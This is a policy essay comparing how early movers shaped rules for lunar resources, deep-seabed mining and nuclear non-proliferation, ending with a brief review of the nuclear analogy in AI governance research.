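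Six years after the first signatures, the central terms are still vague. *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'* (Jones, 2026) quotes the Emirati minister Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, who said that safety zones "could be small, could be big" and needed a precise definition. He also asked, "There's some interference every day, but what is harmful interference?" The signatories also had not settled how to respond to an emergency involving a country outside the group.

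The signatories have at least set up a way to work on these questions. Under a procedure adopted in 2024, they meet twice a year, and NASA reports that they have agreed recommendations on non-interference, data sharing and registration. According to NASA, representatives of some 30 countries practised operating in a crowded lunar environment at a workshop in Lima in May 2026, and they expected more than a dozen landing missions over the next 18 months.

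### Objections from outside and a rival station

China and Russia have refused to join the Accords, which they call US-centric, according to The Strategist's *The Moon's Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024). The Accords' origins support that description. The article quotes an American official who told Reuters that Washington preferred an agreement with "like-minded nations" to a UN treaty, partly because a treaty would take too long and talks with states without space programmes would be unproductive. Later signatories therefore accepted terms they had no part in writing. NASA has not invited China or Russia to join, which a senior NASA official attributed to constraints on the agency's dealings with them.

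Jones suggests that the two countries might also describe safety zones as disguised territorial claims. The strength of that charge depends on how states use the zones. The Accords rule out permanent zones, and signatories promise free access, but the ice example shows that a state could keep others out of a deposit while complying with both provisions.

Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) raised a separate complaint. It argued that other states may not get equitable access to space resources because only a few countries can extract them, and that the use of these resources should benefit all humankind. This revives the concern behind the Moon Agreement. Ownership laws in four countries do not address it, because they cover what a miner may keep but not what it might owe to others.

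Mike Gold, who helped write the Accords at NASA, defended acting first. In 2020 he said he hoped to resolve these matters multilaterally, but that the discussion had to happen immediately and NASA's plans should not wait for the United Nations. Tanja Masson-Zwaan, a space lawyer at Leiden University, thought multilateral talks would eventually be necessary and hoped NASA's purchases would increase pressure for them. Gold's position is reasonable as long as those talks can still change the rules. It becomes weaker with each mine that opens under the American reading, because the mine's owners will resist any rule that would reduce its value.

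China and Russia have begun their own project, the International Lunar Research Station. SpacePolicyOnline reported in July 2026 that the project had 13 participating countries and that its principles were not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those principles allow members to own what they extract or provide for anything like a safety zone.

Senegal, Serbia and Thailand belong to both groups. Gold called each such signature "a special victory" for the Accords. These signatures could equally be a sign that neither group demands much, since the three states would have had to choose if membership of one group required rejecting the other's rules.

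### The United Nations works on the same sentence

A working group of the UN space committee has been drafting recommended principles for space resource activities. Its chair and vice-chair circulated a first draft in March 2025. Freeland and Ahmed's later *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles* uses three colours to distinguish the original text, changes the group made in its meetings, and additions it had not yet discussed in detail.

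The October 2025 draft included a possible principle, taken from the Accords, that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. According to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), states had not reached a common understanding on it, and parts of the sentence were in square brackets to show alternatives. As Rabitz's theory would predict, wording that eight governments signed in 2020 had become a proposal that states from both camps had to negotiate.

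Bracketed draft text published by UNOOSA also contains a rival sentence, which describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space". If ice is legally part of outer space, the treaty's ban on appropriating outer space arguably applies to the ice as well as the ground around it. Another bracketed passage would state that the principles create no binding rights or obligations, so national laws would remain in force whichever sentence was agreed.

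In 2026 the working group asked for a consolidated draft by early September and planned up to six more meetings, aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). The wider committee has struggled with much smaller questions. The Secure World Foundation, which follows space policy, reported that the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in February 2026 and proposed "countries in special situations", which China and several other delegations opposed.

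Deadlock is worse for states that want an international regime than for the United States, which does not need an agreement. Unlike Antarctic krill fishing, lunar mining has no agreed limit that would stay in force if the talks in Vienna failed, so companies would be free to mine under the laws of the United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

### A coalition that nobody has yet tested

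The American reading has spread quickly, but it does not yet meet the tests for lock-in. Many latecomers have accepted it, mostly without giving anything up, but not China, whose acceptance would matter most. Nobody has mined ice at commercial scale, so no state has had to yield a valuable site to another. A signatory could also leave the Accords without breaking a treaty, and would lose little except goodwill and a possible place at NASA's base.

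The right to own extracted material will nevertheless probably outlast the rules on safety zones. The operators of any large station will want to use local water, and if China and Russia melt ice for the crew of their station, they will find it harder to argue that extraction itself is unlawful. They could still distinguish a research station's use from commercial sale, but that is a much narrower argument.

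Safety zones create the kind of distributional conflict Krasner described. Everyone gains from knowing where others are working, so notification is a coordination rule that even rivals have reason to follow. But when a zone contains the best ice, keeping out of it is a restraint rule, and the Accords don't back it with inspections or penalties. The first serious dispute is therefore likely to be over the size of a zone. If the second state to arrive moves elsewhere, it will set a precedent for later arrivals. If it enters the zone and starts drilling, the first state will have to decide how far to go to defend the zone.

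The signatories' promise to build compatible equipment could lock them in sooner than any of this. A space agency that designs its landers around the coalition's fuel connections, power supply and communications would have to rebuild them to work with another station. Once several agencies have built such landers, they would lose hardware as well as goodwill by leaving the Accords, whatever they thought of the sentence about mining.

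## The deep seabed: rules written before anyone could mine

Polymetallic nodules are lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Nobody had mined them commercially by November 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). Yet detailed rules for mining them have existed since 1982, and most of the states that voted for those rules had no way to reach the nodules.

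### The majority declares a common heritage

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that technically advanced states would take over the ocean floor. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. In 1969, despite opposition from the United States and other industrial states, the Assembly declared that states and companies should not exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed.

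The Assembly adopted a fuller declaration of principles in December 1970, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. It declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and placed all mining under a regime that states still had to negotiate. It barred appropriation by companies as well as states. Whether the Outer Space Treaty also bars appropriation by companies is open to dispute.

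The United States voted for the declaration, which was not legally binding and left the design of the regime open. It did not accept that the declaration banned mining until a regime was agreed.

### What the 1982 convention asked of miners

The negotiations lasted from 1973 to 1982 and produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its seabed section, Part XI, created the International Seabed Authority, to which every party to the convention automatically belongs. Part XI also created the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run for all humanity.

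A private company could mine only with a member state as its sponsor and a contract from the Authority. It also had to survey an area with room for two sites, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and give the Authority its data. The Authority would then reserve one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If a company split an area with nodules worth 100 into parts worth 70 and 30, the Authority could take the 70, so the company did best by dividing the area evenly. Developing countries would get a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

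The company also had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market. Production ceilings protected countries that mined the same metals on land. The parties would review the system fifteen years after commercial mining began. If they could not agree within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt and ratify amendments that bound the rest.

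President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention. His administration objected to the technology rule, the production ceilings, the binding amendments and a voting system that it thought gave the United States too little influence. The conference had adopted the convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Britain and West Germany abstained and also declined to sign.

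The majority had tried to prevent such refusals by making the convention a package, so that a state could not join for the navigation rules, which the naval powers wanted, and opt out of Part XI. This issue linkage, of the kind Rabitz describes, failed with the United States, which treated the navigation rules as customary law and relied on them without joining.

### Pioneer areas and national licences

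Industrial states had already begun to build an alternative. In 1980 the US Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets American citizens and companies mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction under an American licence. Congress meant it as an interim law while the treaty talks continued. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight industrial states agreed to avoid licensing overlapping sites.

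The conference made its own offer to companies and states that had already invested in seabed mining. Those that had spent at least $30 million by the start of 1983 could register as "pioneer investors", and developing countries had two more years to qualify. A pioneer received priority over later applicants and, before the convention took effect, the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres. An investor could register only if its government had signed the convention, which gave hesitant states a reason to sign.

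India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered sites in 1987. China, South Korea and a mainly East European consortium followed by 1994, and all seven pioneers later received exploration contracts from the Authority. Like the cut-off date in Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the scheme rewarded early movers. The United States and the consortia with American members did not join.

### The 1994 agreement rewrites the terms

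By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without most of the states that could finance it or mine under it. Commercial mining also looked much further away than it had in the 1970s, which made the production ceilings and the Enterprise's claim on technology less valuable to their supporters. In July 1994, after four years of consultations, the General Assembly adopted an agreement on implementing Part XI that overrides the original text wherever the two conflict.

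| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it is unavailable elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or obtains it through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | Member states have no duty to finance a mine, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling linked to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling |
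| Amendments after the review | Three-quarters of the parties can bind the rest | This procedure no longer applies |

The agreement also changed voting in the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body. Four seats go to major consumers of the metals, four to the states with the largest investments in seabed mining and four to major exporters. A majority of any of these groups can block a substantive decision that does not require consensus. Three of the four largest investors can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. The agreement reserved a seat for the world's largest economy, which the United States could take if it joined.

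Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within three years. The Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved the convention, so the United States stayed outside a regime that other states had rewritten largely to meet its objections. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that the Authority has 172 members, including the European Union, 155 of which are also parties to the 1994 agreement.

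The industrial states obtained these changes by withholding their membership and money, without mining any site in breach of Part XI. The leading space powers also stayed out of the Moon Agreement, but its supporters never made them a comparable offer. The seabed majority kept the ban on appropriation, the Authority and the reserved sites, but gave up most of the provisions that would have transferred money, technology or control from industrial states.

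### Why exploration has contracts and mining has no code

An applicant for an exploration contract submits a plan to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts that the Council elects. If the commission recommends the plan, the 1994 terms require the Council to approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. A contract lasts 15 years, and the Council can extend it five years at a time.

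The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) says the Authority has issued 31 of these contracts, while the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 21 were in force in March 2026.

An exploration contract covers surveys and tests. Commercial mining needs a separate contract, and the Authority has still not completed the mining code, the rules for such contracts. The Council can adopt the code only by consensus, so writing the rules is much harder than approving a plan under them.

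The 1994 agreement lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan under the convention and whatever rules it has. Governments disagreed about whether those words left the Council free to refuse.

Nauru, a Pacific island state that now appears in the Authority's proceedings as Naoero, invoked this two-year rule in June 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company, which is based in Canada. NORI's site came from the areas reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries, so a provision meant to give poorer states a share of the seabed also gave a foreign company access to an area that had already been surveyed.

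The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Companies still had to apply before they could mine, and The Metals Company turned to American law before NORI had applied. But Nauru had shown that one small state with a corporate partner could pressure the entire Authority.

At the July 2026 session, members were still debating environmental limits, liability, royalties, inspection and how to tell which state really controls a contractor. They also disagreed about whether mining should begin at all, and by the end of the session 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Palau's president argued that waiting was wise when the harm might be irreversible.

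Nauru answered that the convention provides no basis for an indefinite ban, and complained that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". The commission reported that contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned, and it blamed the missing code. Because adopting the code requires consensus, opponents of mining can prolong the delay without winning a vote on a moratorium.

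### The Metals Company takes the American route

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including permits for areas beyond national jurisdiction. The Metals Company applied that month through an American subsidiary, TMC USA, because the 1980 act authorises only US citizens and companies to mine.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, changed its procedure in January 2026 to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. TMC USA filed a combined application the next day, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The application enlarged the proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, and the company estimates that the larger area holds 619 million tonnes of nodules.

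NOAA must certify that the applicant is eligible, then prepare an environmental impact statement and take public comments before it decides on the permit. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reported that the certification decision had slipped from the end of October to mid-December 2026. *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter by amandavandyke that is sympathetic to the industry, reported that a NOAA official at a conference that autumn promised the first mining permit within 12 months.

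NOAA had already certified a separate exploration application from TMC USA in May. Conservation groups sued over that decision in September, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

The Metals Company now has subsidiaries on both sides of the legal dispute. NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, hold contracts with the Authority, while TMC USA seeks American permission to mine an area that partly overlaps theirs. Greenpeace argues that the group depends on the Authority's contracts to keep competitors off those sites. If so, the group benefits when other companies obey the rules that its American subsidiary intends to bypass.

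The US government maintains that Part XI is a contract that binds only its parties, so seabed mining remains a freedom of the high seas, as it was before the convention. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, says that any unilateral mining would violate international law. Her position holds only if the ban on appropriation has become customary law that binds the United States too.

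Near-universal membership supports that argument, but four decades of American objections weigh against it. China condemns the American policy, yet in July 2026 it suggested asking judges whether a state outside the convention breaks international law by acting alone in the area. That suggestion implies that the question is unsettled.

### The Authority's cautious response

The Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors had breached their obligations. According to Perera (2026), in *THE ORE WITHOUT A COMMON COURT*, the investigation covered whether the two subsidiaries had supported mining outside the convention or shared information from their exploration contracts. Both companies took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common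 Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious proceedings brought before the chamber.

On 18 July 2026 the chamber ordered the Authority to respect due process and give the companies enough information to answer its questions. The order did not decide whether either company had broken its contract. Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. France, Germany and others said the extension should not affect the investigation. Greenpeace warned that companies could take a lack of consequences as permission to mine unilaterally.

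Members also discussed asking the chamber for an advisory opinion on their duty not to recognise mining claims made outside the convention. They postponed the question to 2027 because many wanted more time to draft it. The commission has until July 2027 to clarify its questions to the companies, so the investigation could still be open when NOAA decides on the permit.

The delay matters most for the reserved sites. Applications outside the convention overlap about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has set aside for the Enterprise. If an American licensee removed the nodules there, developing countries would lose the main material benefit that the 1994 revision left them.

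### Whether the convention still deters investors and buyers

A company can obtain an American permit and still struggle to sell the metal abroad. Article 137 of the convention bars members from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside Part XI. A Japanese smelter, for instance, would have to consider whether it could lawfully buy nodules from TMC USA, and a German bank whether they were good collateral. Perera therefore argues that finance depends on who recognises the miner's rights, and that a processing contract and the terms of a first sale will reveal more than another estimate of the deposit.

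The Metals Company's finances are consistent with this argument. Its chief executive said in *TMC Provides Second Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) that future spending on American processing plants depended on the US government providing most of the money. A company with willing private lenders would have less need to set that condition. But investors might also hesitate because nobody has mined nodules commercially or shown that the metal can be refined at a profit.

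A November 2026 auction of exploration leases off American Samoa offers a rough comparison, because the United States has recognised rights over the seabed there. Only two companies attended, and the winner bid $6 million for more than 31 million acres. Local opposition and lawsuits may have kept other bidders away, but the low price suggests that seabed minerals are a speculative investment even without a dispute over the Authority's powers.

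Some investors and companies are nevertheless willing to take the risk. The Metals Company's shares rose 13 percent on the morning it announced the December date for NOAA's decision, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Legal 500 names three other companies that have applied for American exploration licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

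The convention would deter much less if the United States financed the mine, refined the nodules in Texas and bought the metal. The company has begun planning a plant there, at the Port of Brownsville. If foreign governments refused to recognise the company's title to the metal, that would not stop the sale, though they could still act against ships, contractors or parent companies under their jurisdiction. The Authority's rules would also make the metal more expensive by limiting the choice of lenders, refineries and customers, and American taxpayers would bear much of that cost.

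## Nuclear weapons: a fixed list of powers and inspection for the rest

Unlike the majority that wrote the seabed rules, the United States had the technology it proposed to regulate. In 1946 it alone had atomic bombs, and it offered to place the whole atomic industry under international control. The Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the two governments backed a different rule, which let them keep their bombs and asked nearly all other countries not to acquire any.

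### What the Baruch Plan offered

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the American and British nuclear lead to last three or four years at most. They thought only international agreements could make the United States safe after that. A government report of March 1946, shaped mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, developed this idea. Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, revised the report's proposals and presented the result to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

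*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant able to produce bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and other less dangerous facilities under licence from the Authority.

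This division of work made inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found a national one would know immediately that it was a violation, without having to work out what the plant was for.

Baruch called punishment the heart of the matter. He estimated that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. He therefore wanted to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Baruch proposed to move in stages but gave no dates.

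### Why the Soviet Union refused

Under that sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and stopped its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would have had experience in building one that Soviet scientists lacked. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the weapons first. The risk would then have fallen on the United States, which would have had to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

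Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned Baruch's plan in October as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But the Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that even fairer terms might not have secured an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. When a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, Molotov added permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, with Stalin's approval. The Wilson Center doubts that either man thought agreement possible or even desirable.

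Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his. A recollection that old is weak evidence of what Stalin thought in 1946, but it fits what both governments did. Truman refused to eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The US Energy Department's history adds that the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

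On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, roughly when Bush and Conant had expected the American lead to end.

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so the Soviet Union could see exactly how the rules would keep it in an inferior position. The two countries could agree in 1966 that neither would own the Moon, partly because neither knew which of them would get there first.

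### The 1968 treaty freezes the list

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In the 1950s, while governments were designing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Soviet Union supported India and other developing countries that opposed inspection. A decade later it had its own arsenal and feared a West German one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that a treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

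The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. A state that tested its first bomb in 1968 would have to join as a non-nuclear state and give the bomb up. Any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so each of them can block additions to the list.

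The five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other parties promise not to make or acquire any, and accept inspection. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though with no deadline.

The NPT and the Antarctic Treaty both set a cut-off date. Latecomers could still earn a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, but the NPT gives them no way to become one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

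Latecomers nevertheless had reasons to accept the rule. A government that wants a bomb mainly to deter a neighbour needs one less if that neighbour also gives up the option. In this respect, a restraint rule can grow stronger as more states join. But an aggressive government would gain more from a bomb if none of its neighbours had one, so each state needed some assurance that the others were keeping their promise.

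### How inspectors count plutonium

The IAEA published a model inspection agreement for non-nuclear parties in 1972. Suppose a country that has signed an agreement based on it runs a plant that makes plutonium fuel.

The government first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the plant's design. Inspectors visit to check both. The agency and the government then agree where to measure material entering, leaving and remaining in the plant.

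From then on the plant keeps accounts. If it starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, its books should show 105. If staff then measure the stock and find only 103, the missing 2 kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, may be a measurement error, or may have been diverted to make a bomb. The agency uses 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. A single gap of 2 kilograms is therefore tolerable, but the same gap four years in a row would be alarming because it would add up to 8.

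Inspectors visit regularly to compare the books with their own measurements and samples. They use seals and cameras so they do not have to remeasure everything each time. Accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 5,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 50 kilograms, enough for six bombs.

The model agreement limits routine visits to agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it finds the government's information unsatisfactory. If a government breaks its agreement, the agency's governing board can report it to the Security Council, where each permanent member can veto a penalty. Baruch had wanted to remove this veto because it could protect violators and their friends. Since the People's Republic took China's seat in 1971, the permanent members have been the same five states that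 the treaty lists as nuclear powers.

### What Iraq hid and what the agency changed

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and accepted regular inspections, and the inspectors found its declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had been enriching uranium with electromagnets and had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had visited routinely.

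The accounting had worked as designed, but it could detect only recorded material that went missing, and Iraq had never recorded its secret material. Baruch's plan would have outlawed national enrichment plants whatever their purpose, whereas the NPT lets a state enrich uranium if it declares the plant, so inspectors have to look for undeclared ones.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access. A government that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other buildings on nuclear sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to clean away.

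The protocol can have a large effect on a government's decision to build a hidden plant. Suppose, using invented figures, that the government would lose 100 if caught and that inspectors have a 0.1 chance of finding the plant. It gains from building the plant if a bomb is worth more than 10 to it. If the protocol raises the chance to 0.4, a bomb has to be worth more than 40. Nobody knows the real chance of finding a well-hidden plant.

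The protocol's main weakness is that each state decides whether to accept it. Most have accepted it, but Iran, which had applied it provisionally since 2016, stopped in 2021.

### The extension of 1995

The original treaty gave the latecomers one strong source of leverage. Twenty-five years after it took effect, the parties had to decide by majority vote whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods, and the non-nuclear states had the majority. They could have extended it for ten years, for example, and made the next extension depend on how much the five nuclear powers had disarmed.

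In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In exchange, the non-nuclear states received a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. These were political commitments with no penalty for missing them. States finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

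The treaty's original fixed term gave the non-nuclear states a date on which they could all reconsider together. After the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, the five nuclear-weapon states no longer needed anyone's agreement to keep their status. Any party can still leave on three months' notice if it considers its supreme interests in danger, but a state that leaves alone exposes itself to pressure and loses access to nuclear trade.

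However, their threat to let the treaty lapse was never entirely credible, because they depended on it too. Without it, they would have lost the assurance that their neighbours were staying non-nuclear. Many therefore supported the extension for their own security, so American pressure does not fully explain the result.

The Antarctic krill rules suggested that an early leader should avoid expiry dates. The NPT shows that leaders can instead accept a trial period to win over doubtful states, then have it removed once those states rely on the rule. The risk is that those states refuse to remove it, or demand far greater concessions than the five nuclear-weapon states made in 1995.

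### Four states outside the freeze

In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are now nine: the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), an AFP report, cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them American or Russian.

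India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off, and in 1998 it carried out tests and openly declared itself a nuclear-armed state. Pakistan tested its own weapons within weeks. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though outside experts generally think it has had them since about 1967. None of the three had joined the treaty, so they did not break it. Their cases show that the freeze could not bind states with strong reasons to stay out.

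India also obtained much of what membership offered. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, exempted it from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their facilities. India can therefore buy civilian technology while keeping its weapons, even though the leaders have not changed the treaty to add it to the list.

North Korea is a harder case for the treaty because it had accepted the terms when it joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would withdraw. It suspended that decision in June, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Inspectors had detected the problem, but other governments could not agree on a response strong enough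 to stop the programme. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite the economic cost of sanctions.

South Africa is the best evidence on the other side. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1991. It clearly could have kept its weapons and stayed out, although the end of the Cold War and of apartheid had changed what it wanted from a bomb. Many other parties' membership is weaker evidence, because they had no means of building a bomb or relied on an American promise of protection.

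### The failed conference of 2026

The parties review the treaty every five years. They must agree unanimously to adopt a final document, and they last did so in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked a document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, one of the promises attached to the 1995 extension. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces occupied.

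The 2026 conference failed on 22 May, mainly over Iran, which the United States and Israel had bombed in 2025 and 2026. Their targets included nuclear sites subject to inspection. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text to a decision.

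Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) notes that a single regional issue caused all three deadlocks and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that some other dispute might have stopped the conference if Iran had not. Chatham House's view seems more plausible, because Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on strengthening the review process.

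The drafts also show how little the non-nuclear states could get. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, but the fourth omitted it. Negotiators had also removed criticism of states that were expanding their arsenals and a reference to a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the five for the lack of meaningful new steps. The association campaigns for disarmament, but the changes to the text support its complaint.

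The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force with 191 parties. Like the Antarctic rules, it has no end date, so its terms stay in place when the parties deadlock. This suits the five recognized nuclear powers better than the states that want disarmament. More than 70 states have joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has. Like the supporters of the Moon Agreement, the ban's supporters could write a different rule but could not apply it to the states that mattered most.

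The greater danger to the freeze is that non-nuclear states will conclude it no longer protects them. Iran stayed in the treaty and two nuclear-armed states bombed its facilities, while North Korea left and built nuclear weapons. The comparison is incomplete because Iran had also restricted inspectors' access and enriched uranium well beyond the needs of its power reactors, but a government worried about its own security might still decide to leave early. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes not to assume that other states would keep their promises if the five neglected disarmament. The next review is due in 2031.

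### Safety rules after Chernobyl

Rules on reactor safety developed separately from those on weapons. Rabitz gives them as his example of late rules that change little. In 1978 the IAEA issued safety standards that no state had to follow. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and within a year governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of an accident and one on helping the affected country. Both turned existing practice into law and dealt with the aftermath of accidents, not their prevention.

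The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and made existing technical provisions binding. Its rules on reporting and review are weak, and its article on closing unsafe reactors is vague. How openly governments must report accidents was still unsettled when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011. Rabitz cites research that traces these gaps to rules modelled on the nuclear industry's preferences, and he attributes the outcome to lock-in.

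Weapons inspection changed much more after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme than safety oversight did after its own shock. Within six years, inspectors had new declarations, new rights of access and new techniques. Interests may explain this contrast better than lock-in does, because early leaders seem readier after a shock to strengthen rules that bind others. Stricter weapons inspection fell mainly on non-nuclear states, while stricter safety oversight would have applied to American, Soviet and French reactors too.

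### What AI researchers take from the nuclear case

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Many commentators reject the analogy because software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, AI changes faster than nuclear technology, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Scholars therefore often doubt that an agency modelled on the IAEA would work, and several look to controls on advanced chips instead.

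Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is useful even without close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered equally ambitious ones. The review also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who warn, based on the Baruch Plan, that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. They doubt that the major powers will reach an AI agreement like the NPT until they agree on what stability between them would mean.

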